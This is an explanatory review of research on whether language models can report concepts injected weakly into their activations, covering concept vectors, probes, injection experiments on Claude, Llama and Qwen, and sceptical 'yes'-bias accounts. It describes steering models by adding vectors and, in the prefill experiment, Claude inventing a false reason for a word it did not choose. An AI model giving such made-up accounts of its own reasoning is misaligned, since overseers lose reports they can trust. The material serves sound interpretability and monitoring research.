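# Whether language models can report concepts that make up only a small share of their internal activations

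## Activations, concept vectors and what a small share means

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. To make one prediction, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study these numbers, can often find human concepts in them, such as bread, secrecy, or the presence of a bug in a piece of code. More recently, several groups have asked whether a model can also answer questions about its own internal state, and whether its answers depend on that state or only sound as if they do. In most of their experiments, they add a single concept at considerable strength. A minority concept, which makes up only a small share of the activations, is a harder case. It matters for safety because signs of deception, or of a model treating a conversation as a test, may be faint compared with the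 activations involved in composing an answer.

Whether a model reports a concept presumably depends on how small a share of its activations the concept makes up. Researchers measure that share in several ways, which give very different numbers for the same activation.

### The residual stream and the directions in it

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers called its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation* (many papers write *hidden state*). The running total that the layers read from and add to is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs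 of all the layers so far. The stream itself does no processing, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer adds its output to the activation, so a single activation can represent several things at once. The activation at the word "bank" may represent the word itself, its part of speech, the topic of the paragraph and some trace of what the user wants, all summed into one list of numbers.

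A list of 5,120 numbers is also an arrow in a space of 5,120 dimensions, with a length and a direction. A *concept vector* is a direction in that space that stands for a concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, Lindsey (2026) gave the model a prompt of the form "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation at the token just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The subtraction cancels what the prompts have in common, so the remainder is mostly specific to the word. If researchers add a large enough multiple of the vector to the activations of a running model, the output drifts toward that word, which is some evidence that the direction represents the intended concept. In *concept injection*, the experiment behind most of the evidence on self-report,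 researchers add the vector and then ask the model what it notices.

### Reading an activation from outside

The simplest tool for detecting a concept in activations is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from texts with and without the concept. A probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products (a dot product), and classifies the concept as present if the total passes a threshold. A successful probe shows that researchers with labelled examples can extract information about the concept from the activations, but not whether any later layer of the model uses that information.

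The *logit lens* needs no training. A model normally multiplies its last activation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation from a middle layer, and researchers read off the words with the highest scores. This works only to the extent that the middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Early layers often don't, and the readout is then gibberish. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes a corrected version, the Jacobian lens. Its word directions define what the paper calls the J-space, the part of the activations tied to words the model could say. Researchers also train separate models, called *activation readers*, to describe another model's activations in words.

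### Detection, identification and false alarms

In a self-report experiment, researchers question the model instead of using a probe. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of open-weight models, the researchers told the model that they would inject a thought on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. A second language model graded the replies. *Detection* means that the model reports an injection or something unusual. *Identification* means that it names the right concept. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of trials without an injection in which the reply still counts as a detection.

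Detection and identification can occur separately, and identification is in one way easier. If an experimenter adds the "bread" direction in a late layer, the word "bread" becomes more likely whatever the question was, so a reply that contains it proves little. To answer yes on injected trials and no on the others, the model needs some internal signal that its state does not fit the context. Because the two can differ, the same study also measured forced identification, in which the researchers wrote the start of the reply, up to the point where it says what the thought is about, and checked which concept the model supplied.

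A detection rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has not had the training that turns it into an assistant. In that study, it reported a detection on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. The assistant version raised no false alarms in the same setup. Lindsey likewise found none in 100 control trials for each production Claude model, though zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

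Psychologists distinguish a reporter's *sensitivity*, which is how well it tells signal from no signal, from its *criterion*, which is how much evidence it requires before it says yes. The detection rate depends on both. The usual measure of sensitivity is $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the detection rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve. A reporter with a $d'$ of 2 and an unbiased criterion detects 84% of signals and raises false alarms on 16% of blank trials. If it tightens its criterion until it raises a false alarm on only one blank trial in a thousand, it detects about 14% of signals, although the evidence available to it hasn't changed. Assistant models commonly show a low detection rate with almost no false alarms, which could result from either weak evidence or a strict criterion.

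The *reporting threshold* is the strength at which a model reports a concept at some stated rate, such as half the time. It is ambiguous in the same way, and it also depends on which replies count. Lindsey scored garbled replies as failures, whereas *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) computes its detection rates only over coherent replies and explicit denials of introspection. At high strengths, where many replies are garbled, the second method will give a higher detection rate for the same behaviour.

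### What "share" can mean

Perhaps the most natural measure of a concept's share is its weight in a mixture. An experimenter could add 80% of one concept vector to 20% of another and say that the second concept has a 20% share.

Injection studies instead set the length of the added vector, and they use different units. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), the added vector is a direction of length one, multiplied by the typical length of an activation at that layer and then by the strength, so a strength of 0.1 means one tenth of a typical activation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does much the same, but uses the length of the particular activation it changes. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), the strength multiplies only a vector of length one, so it is an absolute length that may be large or trivial relative to that model's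 activations. *Content-Agnostic* multiplies the extracted concept vector without rescaling it first. It retained strengths of 7 to 10 for a Llama model, while Lindsey had most success on Claude at 2 and 4, but because the units differ, these numbers don't show that Llama needed an injection three times as large.

The *cosine* avoids the problem of units. It is the dot product of the activation and the concept vector divided by the product of their lengths, so it runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two are perpendicular. Its square is the fraction of the activation's squared length that lies along the concept's direction. Unlike the other measures, these fractions add up to 100% over a full set of perpendicular directions, by Pythagoras. *Share* will mean this fraction unless another measure is named.

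Suppose the rest of the activation has length 1 and a perpendicular concept vector of length 0.1 is added to it. The new length is $\sqrt{1 + 0.01} \approx 1.005$, the cosine between the concept vector and the new activation is $0.1/1.005 \approx 0.10$, and the concept's share of the squared length is $0.01/1.01$, or about 1%. For the 80/20 mixture of two perpendicular vectors, each of length 1, the total length is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.825$. The smaller component has a cosine of $0.2/0.825 \approx 0.24$ with the mixture and a share of $0.04/0.68$, or 5.9%. That concept can correctly be described as 20% of the activation by weight or 6% by squared length. Its weight would have to be one third for its share of the squared length to reach 20%.

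Real concept vectors are seldom exactly perpendicular, so the cosine with one vector also picks up content that belongs to other concepts. If the two vectors in the 80/20 mixture have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, the measured share of the smaller one rises from 5.9% to 25%, and it would be 9% even if the mixture contained none of it. The measured share can also be too low. A concept vector is an estimate from one kind of prompt, and if its cosine with the direction the model uses in a new context is only 0.7, the estimate captures about half of the concept's true share.

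Besides making up a small share of the activation at one token, a concept can be strong at only a few tokens. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored every token (or image patch) by its dot product with a concept vector. They then compared the tokens that human labels assigned to the concept with tokens from samples where it was absent. On one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the concept's tokens on average scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. Still, most images that contained the concept had at least one token that scored well above those from images without it. On COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a detector that used only the extreme scores reached an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.83, against 0.67 for one that averaged over all tokens.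 Averaging can therefore make a concept look weak when it is strong at a few tokens, and an experiment that injects the same vector at every token won't resemble that case.

### How small a share chance alone would produce

Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.10 is much more unusual there than in three dimensions. A random vector has about $1/d$ of its squared length in each of the $d$ dimensions, as *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) works out for 384 dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives this standard deviation as 0.036 for 768 dimensions, which would put a cosine of 0.10 just under three standard deviations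 from zero. In 5,120 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.014, and the same cosine is seven standard deviations from zero. The share expected by chance is then 0.02%, so a 1% share is about fifty times the chance level.

| Weight of the smaller vector in the mixture | Its length relative to the larger | Cosine with the whole | Share of squared length | Standard deviations from chance, 5,120 dimensions |
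|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 50% | 51 |
| 33% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 20% | 32 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 5.9% | 17 |
| 9% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 7 |
| 4% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17% | 3 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.7 |

The table assumes that the vectors are perpendicular and had equal lengths before mixing. On these figures, chance becomes a serious alternative explanation only when a concept's weight falls to around 4%, at least for someone who already knows which concept to look for. A search over 100,000 candidate directions needs a stricter threshold, because about 135 of them would pass three standard deviations by chance. A 1% share would still stand out, because the highest chance result among the 100,000 would usually be only a little over four standard deviations.

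*Steering Awareness* (2025), which trains models to detect injections, gives the corresponding formula for the best possible linear detector. If the ordinary variation between activations follows a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$ (a table of how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together), a vector $v$ added at strength $\alpha$ has a signal-to-noise ratio of $\alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$. If the variation is spread evenly over 5,120 dimensions, a vector one tenth as long as the typical activation has a ratio of about 7. A threshold halfway between the detector's average outputs with and without the vector would give the wrong answer about twice in 10,000 trials. So in the ideal case, a probe should easily detect a 1% concept.

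### Why real activations are less kind

The background is spread unevenly across dimensions, unlike in the ideal case. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that a single dimension of Llama-3.1-8B, number 788 of 4,096, held 32% of the variance in the residual stream, compared with the 0.02% it would hold if the variance were spread evenly. In Qwen2.5-7B one dimension held 59%, while the largest in OLMo-3-7B held only 1.4%. These outliers are examples of massive activations, which earlier research links to how models direct attention to certain tokens. Massive activations can be largely independent of the input.

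Such a dimension makes a concept's share look smaller by inflating the total. If it takes up 32% of an activation's squared length, a concept with 1% of the whole has about 1.5% of what remains. The distortion can be much larger. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component, the direction with the most variance, held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. At 99.9%, no ordinary concept could have a 1% share on average, because only 0.1% is left for all other content. They also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features, on Qwen-2.5-7B. These accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction, where a minority concept would normally be.

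The size of the outlier depends heavily on which tokens are included in the average. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The 3% and Reblitz-Richardson's 32% can't come from the same sample, because the first principal component always accounts for at least as much variance as any single dimension. A share is almost impossible to interpret without knowing the model, layer and token positions.

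The effect of an outlier dimension on a probe is less obvious, because a good probe can give that dimension little weight. In an example with 4,096 dimensions, one dimension has 32% of the variance, the rest is spread evenly over the others, and the added vector is one tenth as long as the typical activation. If the vector avoids the outlier dimension, the formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 7.8, slightly better than the 6.4 it gives with no outlier. If the vector lies along the outlier dimension, the ratio is 0.18 and the concept is undetectable. Both vectors have a share of about 1%, so the share alone doesn't determine whether a concept is decodable.

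Uneven variance across dimensions distorts cosines even more. Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same pattern of variance as real activations and recorded the cosine that only 5% of pairs exceeded. With equal variance across 5,120 dimensions, this threshold would be about 0.03. It was 0.26 for OLMo-3, 0.90 for Llama-3.1 and 0.995 for Qwen2.5, so a cosine of 0.10 in any of these models is not evidence that two directions are related. The main remedy is to divide each dimension by its own standard deviation before measuring cosines.

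Rescaling works less well at the token just before the model's reply. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations there varied in few directions, equivalent to roughly 9 to 15 independent dimensions in each of four models, with no outlier to explain this in OLMo-3 or Llama-3.1. Rescaling raised those counts only modestly. In a space of 15 dimensions, the typical chance cosine is 0.26. Lindsey's recipe records its concept vectors at about this token, and a model's answer to a question about its own state also begins around here.

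A suitable probe can often detect a concept with a small share of the activations, but that doesn't guarantee that the model will report it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, in which the logit lens found signs of an injection in the middle layers while the model's replies mostly denied it. Lindsey describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.1, after an injection of the "ocean" vector, replied that it detected no injected thought and then added that the ocean remained calm. The concept was strong enough to appear by name in the reply, even though the model denied detecting it. Researchers disagree about where and why a report can fail between the layer that holds a concept and the words of the answer.

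## The view that models have limited access to the concepts they represent

The most favourable reading of these experiments is that a model has real but limited access to the concepts it represents. On this view, a correct report depends on the concept itself, and the many misses show that access is unreliable rather than absent. The main evidence is Lindsey's study of Claude models, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. He claims only that some reports track internal states, which he calls functional introspective awareness, and leaves open whether anything in the model resembles human self-awareness.

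### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria, including *accuracy* and *grounding*. A description is accurate if it is true. It is grounded if it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. If a model calls itself a transformer only because it learned the phrase in training, its description is accurate but not grounded.

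*Internality* requires that the internal state cause the description without going through text the model has already written. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which researchers injected representations of the Golden Gate Bridge into a model, which then talked about the bridge incessantly. The model seemed not to notice this until its replies had mentioned the bridge several times, by which point anyone reading the transcript could have noticed it too.

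The last criterion, *metacognitive representation*, requires the model to represent internally that it has a thought before or while reporting it. Suppose researchers push a model toward the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as most answers to that question would, and then complete the sentence with "love". The answer is accurate and grounded, but the model could produce it without representing the fact that it was thinking about love.

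The order of the reply matters so much to Lindsey because a model that claims to detect a concept before the concept has appeared in the text can't have inferred it from its own words. The order is good evidence of internality but only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, which Lindsey says he does not demonstrate directly. *Introspection or entropy?*, a critical replication on open models, agrees that these two criteria separate introspection from reports that merely correlate with a state, but argues that current open models meet neither.

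### The injection protocol

Lindsey began with a random list of 50 words, including "dust", "secrecy", "algorithms" and "volcanoes". He made a concept vector for each word with the "Tell me about" prompt, subtracting the average for 100 other words. He injected each vector into the layer it came from.

In the test conversation, a researcher first explains that half of the trials will include an injected "thought". The model's reply, "Ok", was written in advance by Lindsey. The researcher then announces Trial 1 and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts at the line break before "Trial 1" and continues at every later token, including the ones the model generates. The vector therefore affects the model's whole answer but not its processing of the explanation.

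Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the first 100 tokens of each reply. A reply succeeded if it was coherent, claimed to notice an injected thought, and named the right concept or a closely related one. The claim had to come before the name or together with it, so a reply that opened with the concept word failed. Another reply failed because Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal mental state, before remarking that this was odd and correctly identifying the injection.

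### Results by strength, layer and model

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine production models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. Ten successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate between 11% and 33%, and picking the best of many settings tends to inflate the result. However, a run with a slightly different question gave 18%, which suggests the inflation isn't large.

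Lucky guesses can't explain these successes, because the model gave no false alarms in 100 control trials and a guess would also have had to name the right concept. A more serious possibility is that injection makes the model say yes to anything. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. The model didn't say yes more often.

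The model might also claim a detection because that is the easiest way to start talking about the injected concept. The run that gave 18% was designed to check this by letting the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the injected one either way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-authored, tested two open models with a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. The models still detected injections at moderate rates with no false alarms.

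The model's success at reporting an injected concept depended heavily on the strength of the injection. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and found that 2 and 4 worked about equally well. At low strengths, Opus 4.1 typically replied that it detected nothing. At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply. Injecting "dust" led the model to describe a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and injecting "vegetables" led it to say that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even stronger injections produced garbled text. Anthropic calls the range between the low and high strengths a "sweet spot". The position of this range varied by concept, and the model missed some concepts even at strengths that were sufficient for others.

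These strengths can't be converted into shares because they multiply the concept vector, and Lindsey gives neither the length of the vectors nor that of the activations. If, for illustration, a concept vector were a fifth as long as the activation and perpendicular to it, strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would give it shares of about 4%, 14%, 39% and 72%. While the share is small, doubling the strength roughly quadruples it. An injection that the model usually misses could therefore still make up well over 1% of the activation.

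The results also depended on the layer where the concept was injected. After injections in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising that anything had been injected, or recognised the injection only after the word had appeared. This fits the distinction between having an urge to say a word and being aware of that urge, because a vector added late passes through few layers before it affects the output.

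Among the other Claude models, success didn't follow general capability closely. Some older ones tended to refuse the exercise. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants, which share a base model with the production version but have training that discourages refusals. Several of these raised many false alarms, although the variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 made considerably more correct reports than false ones. None of the base models he tested made correct reports at a higher rate than it raised false alarms. Post-training therefore seems to matter a great deal, either because it creates the ability or because it gets models to use it.

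Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it had some success in every category, including famous people, countries and verbs. The model noticed random vectors much less often. Lindsey had to make them as long as a concept vector at strength 8 to get any detections, and even then the model reported only 9 in 100. This supports the view, because a model that reacted to any disturbance of a given size should have noticed random vectors about as often as real concepts.

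Another result fits the view less well. When Lindsey reversed the direction of the concept vectors, the model detected them about as often as the originals, although at a strength of 4. A reversed "bread" vector has no obvious meaning, and the words the model offered, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", showed no pattern. He suspects that the detections were genuine but that the model made up the words. If so, the model can detect a vector without being able to name a concept for it, and a correct name after a detection is weaker evidence of access to content than it seems.

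The model also did far worse when the prompt didn't describe the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes on 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested any awareness of the concept. *Mechanisms* also found fewer detections and more false alarms in its open models with a similar question. In ordinary use, nobody tells the model that a particular concept may be present, so the 20% success rate with the fuller prompt is probably a poor guide to how often it would mention one unprompted.

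### Evidence from injected thoughts and prefilled words

Two of Lindsey's other experiments test access to content more directly, because they don't ask whether an injection took place. In one, he injected a concept only at the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either which word it thought about as it read the sentence or to repeat the sentence exactly. A judge matched the answer to the first question to the closest of ten words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. All the models did well above chance on the two tasks combined, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The models could still copy the sentence, so the injection hadn't simply overwritten it. But the Opus models did substantially worse when the prompt didn't tell them to answer immediately.

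The other experiment uses prefilling, a feature of Claude that lets users write part of the model's reply in advance. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word as its answer. In one example, the sentence described a painting hanging crookedly on a wall and the answer was "bread". When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that, it usually apologised and called the answer an accident.

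He then repeated the conversation with the "bread" vector injected at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled answer. This time the model often accepted the word as intended. It also invented a reason, claiming it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after a line about a crooked painting.

The controls make this some of the best evidence that a vector's content matters. Lindsey also injected a random other word to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect, and the matching concept reduced apologies more than the random word did. An injection after the prefilled word, during the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. So the model seems to use activations from before its answer, not only the visible text, to judge whether the answer was its own. The effect appeared in many of the models but was strongest in Opus 4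 and 4.1.

This ability still falls well short of reporting a concept. The model only has to compare an earlier activation with a word already in the text, and Lindsey suggests that attention heads, which retrieve information from earlier tokens, could do this by checking whether the two match. Naming an unknown concept is harder because the model has to produce the word itself. The comparison also worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1, rather than two thirds of the way through, as naming did. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the two abilities rely on separate mechanisms, and he thinks several narrow mechanisms are likelier than one general system for monitoring thoughts. A model might therefore use a weak concept to check its own output but be unable to name it when asked.

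### The disputed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

Only Anthropic can run injection experiments on Claude, so other researchers have turned to open models. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post, tested a very large model from Meta and found no successes in 400 trials by Lindsey's standard. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Lederman and Mahowald, found that the same model detected some injections and correctly named some of the injected concepts, though the two studies differ in several ways.

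| | *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* | *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2 ("love" and "all caps") | 821 |
| Layers, out of 126 | 84; also 70, 90 and 100 | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 |
| Replies counted | All | Coherent replies and denials of introspection |
| Result | No reply met all four of Lindsey's conditions | At layer 30, 31.7% detected and 12.9% correctly named |
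| False alarms | 0 of 80 | 0 of 50 |

The choice of layer probably explains much of the disagreement. The failed replication injected concepts at layer 84, about two thirds of the way through Llama, because that depth had worked best for Claude in Lindsey's experiments. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30, a quarter of the way through. Their detection rate fell to 4.3% at layer 70, and the rate of correctly naming the concept fell to 0.7% at layer 80. The two studies' results nearly agree at the layers both covered.

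Differences in scoring widened the gap further. Lederman and Mahowald left out garbled replies and told their judge to be very lenient about related words, so that "weather" would count for "lightning". The failed replication counted only coherent replies that claimed a detection and then named the concept. Some of the replies behind the 12.9% might not have met that standard.

The two concepts in the failed replication may also have been hard to detect. When *Mechanisms* tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, it divided them into an easier and a harder group of roughly equal size. The model detected the easier ones on 66% of trials and the harder ones on only 9%. The failed replication ran 80 trials at each of its five main strengths. If Llama had matched Opus's 20% success rate, the chance of no success in 80 independent trials would be less than one in ten million. But the trials repeated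 the same two concepts, "love" and "all caps", so they are strong evidence about those concepts in the layers tested and only weak evidence about others.

A weak injection is a less convincing explanation. In *Same size, different mind*, bamdad warns, based on tests with Qwen models, that a strength chosen to keep the text coherent can fall well below the level needed for detection and give a negative result that passes every routine check. But the Llama replication increased the strength until the model reliably named the concept, and by then the text was nonsense. A finer search around that point found no setting at which the model both named the concept and wrote coherently. The replication also used a compressed version of Llama with lower numerical precision, which the post acknowledges could have disrupted the activations.

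The post tentatively concludes that introspection by Lindsey's standard comes from Anthropic's particular training of very large Claude models. Results from other open models make this less likely. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, like Claude, had a substantial detection rate and few false alarms, although Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection. The smaller Llama scored much better than Claude, but the study argues against taking this result at face value, because the models that reported injections also reported them when the researchers had only altered the text.

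Training after the base stage does seem to matter, including training by developers other than Anthropic. *Mechanisms* tested copies of OLMo 3.1 32B that its developers published after each stage of training. The base version and the one trained to imitate good replies couldn't distinguish injections from control trials. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies.

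### What the view predicts for weak concepts

If a model has limited access to its concepts, its reports should become rarer as a concept gets weaker, but those that remain should still name the right concept. A model that reported "volcanoes" on 20% of trials at one strength might do so on 5% at a lower strength, and its other replies should mostly be denials rather than confident reports of some other word.

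The success rate could fall steeply even if the model's access declines gradually, because Claude raises so few false alarms. Suppose that a success counts as a detection and that sensitivity is proportional to strength. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the highest rate readily consistent with the control trials, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed about 9% of the time at half the strength. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would succeed about 2% of the time. The model could therefore almost stop reporting a concept while its internal evidence for that concept was still half as strong as before.

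Lindsey's results match the first part of the prediction, since denials were typical at low strengths. They are less informative about the second part, because his main measure combines detection with correct naming. A fall in that measure could mean the model detected fewer injections, or detected as many but named fewer of them correctly. At strengths high enough for Llama to report injections fairly often, Lederman and Mahowald's data show that it named the concept correctly in about 41% of its detections at the best layer, even with a lenient judge.

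It is also uncertain whether the prediction applies to concepts that arise naturally. Lindsey measured some of these by telling models to think about a word while they copied an unrelated sentence, but he didn't ask the models to report them. An injected concept may be noticeable because it has no connection to the conversation around it. A weak concept that fits its context might be harder to detect at the same share of the activations, even for a model that can read their content.

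## The view that reports show a disturbance or a bias, not the concept

Sceptics argue that a model can report an injected thought about volcanoes without reading the concept from its own activations. They attribute such reports to side effects of the injection. The injected vector makes the word "volcanoes" more likely in whatever the model writes, and a large vector added from outside may disturb the model's processing in ways unrelated to volcanoes. Some sceptics accept that the model notices a disturbance but deny that it knows which concept was injected. Others doubt that it notices anything, because an injection may simply make the answer "yes" more likely.

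### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* makes the case for the milder position. Lederman and Mahowald gave Lindsey's test to Llama 3.1 405B and to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. They injected each of their 821 concepts into Qwen at 15 layers and five strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials.

At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of trials, against 31.7% for Llama, and neither model raised a false alarm. Qwen had only 30 control trials, though, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%. Both models named the concept correctly much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Qwen also detected injections best at layer 30 but named concepts best at layer 70, which would be odd if a single process did both.

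Guessing among 821 possible concepts can't produce correct names at these rates. Lederman and Mahowald attribute the correct names to the injection itself, which continues while the model answers and biases the text toward the concept. On their account, the model detects something unusual, has to name it, and sometimes produces the right word because of the injected vector.

When the vector doesn't supply the word, the model seems to fall back on a default. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and about 75% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts it had received. Qwen may guess "apple" partly because it tends to produce that word anyway. When the researchers asked it to name a word, with no injection, it gave "apple" a probability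 of 97%. But Llama gave "apple" a probability of only 0.01%, so its guesses of "apple" remain unexplained.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with partial access to the content would make related mistakes, and that these models don't. This argument is weaker than it seems, because their lenient judge counted related words as correct, so any guess marked wrong was unrelated almost by definition. The better evidence is that the models rarely gave a correct or nearly correct name, and that most of Qwen's other guesses were the same word whatever the concept.

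They also replaced the prefilled "Ok" in Lindsey's protocol with the name of the injected concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. For injections at layer 35, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. Its detection rate didn't rise by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer. Detection and naming can therefore change by different amounts, although the result doesn't show how the model finds a name when the text contains no hint. Neither model falsely reported an injection in this condition, so the word alone didn't lead them to claim one.

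The most direct test of the account was to stop the injection at the end of the user's question, so that no vector was active while Qwen wrote its answer. Detection hardly changed. Qwen mentioned the concept less often after injections at layers 50 to 90, as the account predicts, but about as often as before after injections at layers 20 to 40. An active vector can't have caused the mentions after early-layer injections, so the information must have come from activations stored while the model processed the prompt. This doesn't prove that the model recognised the concept, since a model that has just read the word "volcanoes" is also more likely to write it later.

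The timing of the answers is harder to interpret. For injections in the early layers, Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 for those at layer 35. Many replies had already claimed a detection in their first word. Lederman and Mahowald think the delay is the time it takes the vector to overcome the default guess. But a model that read the concept slowly would show the same delay.

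In Lindsey's study, Claude was poor at detecting random vectors, which is some evidence against a purely content-free mechanism. But the random vectors matched the concept vectors in length, not necessarily in how much they disturbed the model. Later layers presumably respond more to the directions they normally use, so a "bread" vector may disrupt the model more than a random vector of equal length. Claude could also detect reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, and this also suggests that it may be detecting a disturbance rather than a concept.

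*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder for the account to explain. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model retained information about which of nine concepts had been injected earlier in its context, after the injection had ended. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist even if the mechanism behind the model's self-reports has no access to them. That may be right, but a model that could reliably pick the concept from a list would be useful either way, at least to someone whose list included the right concept.

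### The bias toward "yes"

A low false-alarm rate doesn't rule out the more sceptical position, because control trials contain no injection and so can't reveal a bias that the injection itself creates. To detect such a bias, researchers have to inject a concept and ask about something else.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They injected a concept into one sentence of the prompt and asked the model whether it detected a thought there. They compared the scores, or logits, that the model gave to "YES" and "NO" before it chose a word. Without an injection, "NO" led by 3.96. The strongest injection at the first layer they tested cut that lead by 3.19. On questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, the same injection cut the lead of "NO" by 3.22. Across 40 combinations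 of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999.

The initial scoring gave a detection accuracy of 97.3% for the same injection. It subtracts the model's usual preference for "NO" and counts any remaining shift toward "YES" as a detection. On the average figures, "NO" still led by 0.77 after the injection, so the probability of "YES" (ignoring all other words) rose from about 2% to 32%. The 97.3% is therefore much higher than the rate at which the model answered "YES", even before considering the bias.

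Lindsey had checked for a bias by asking Claude unrelated questions, but *Introspection or entropy?* argues that counting yes answers can miss one. Suppose an injection raises the score of "yes" by 4 relative to "no". If "no" started 10 ahead, the probability of a yes rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, and the experimenter will almost certainly see no change. If "no" started only 2 ahead, the probability rises from 12% to 88%. A model is presumably much more certain that the Earth isn't flat than that nobody has altered its activations, so the bias may show up only when it is asked about its activations.

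The post therefore compared scores in 14 open models, with 50 concepts. On average, an injection moved the detection question toward "yes" by almost exactly as much as it moved the factual questions, but the models differed widely. In the Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the detection question moved 4.14 further toward "yes" than the factual questions did. In the one with 32 billion, it moved 2.83 less. The near-zero average difference therefore doesn't rule out that some of these models detect injections.

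The model's initial certainty predicted the shifts much better. Injections tended to shrink the gap between "yes" and "no", whichever was ahead, so the answer to a question such as "Is the Earth round?" often moved toward "no". The post concludes that an injection makes the model less certain of its answers in general. (*Entropy* in the title is a measure of uncertainty.) If the model then happens to say yes, the active vector helps it name the concept.

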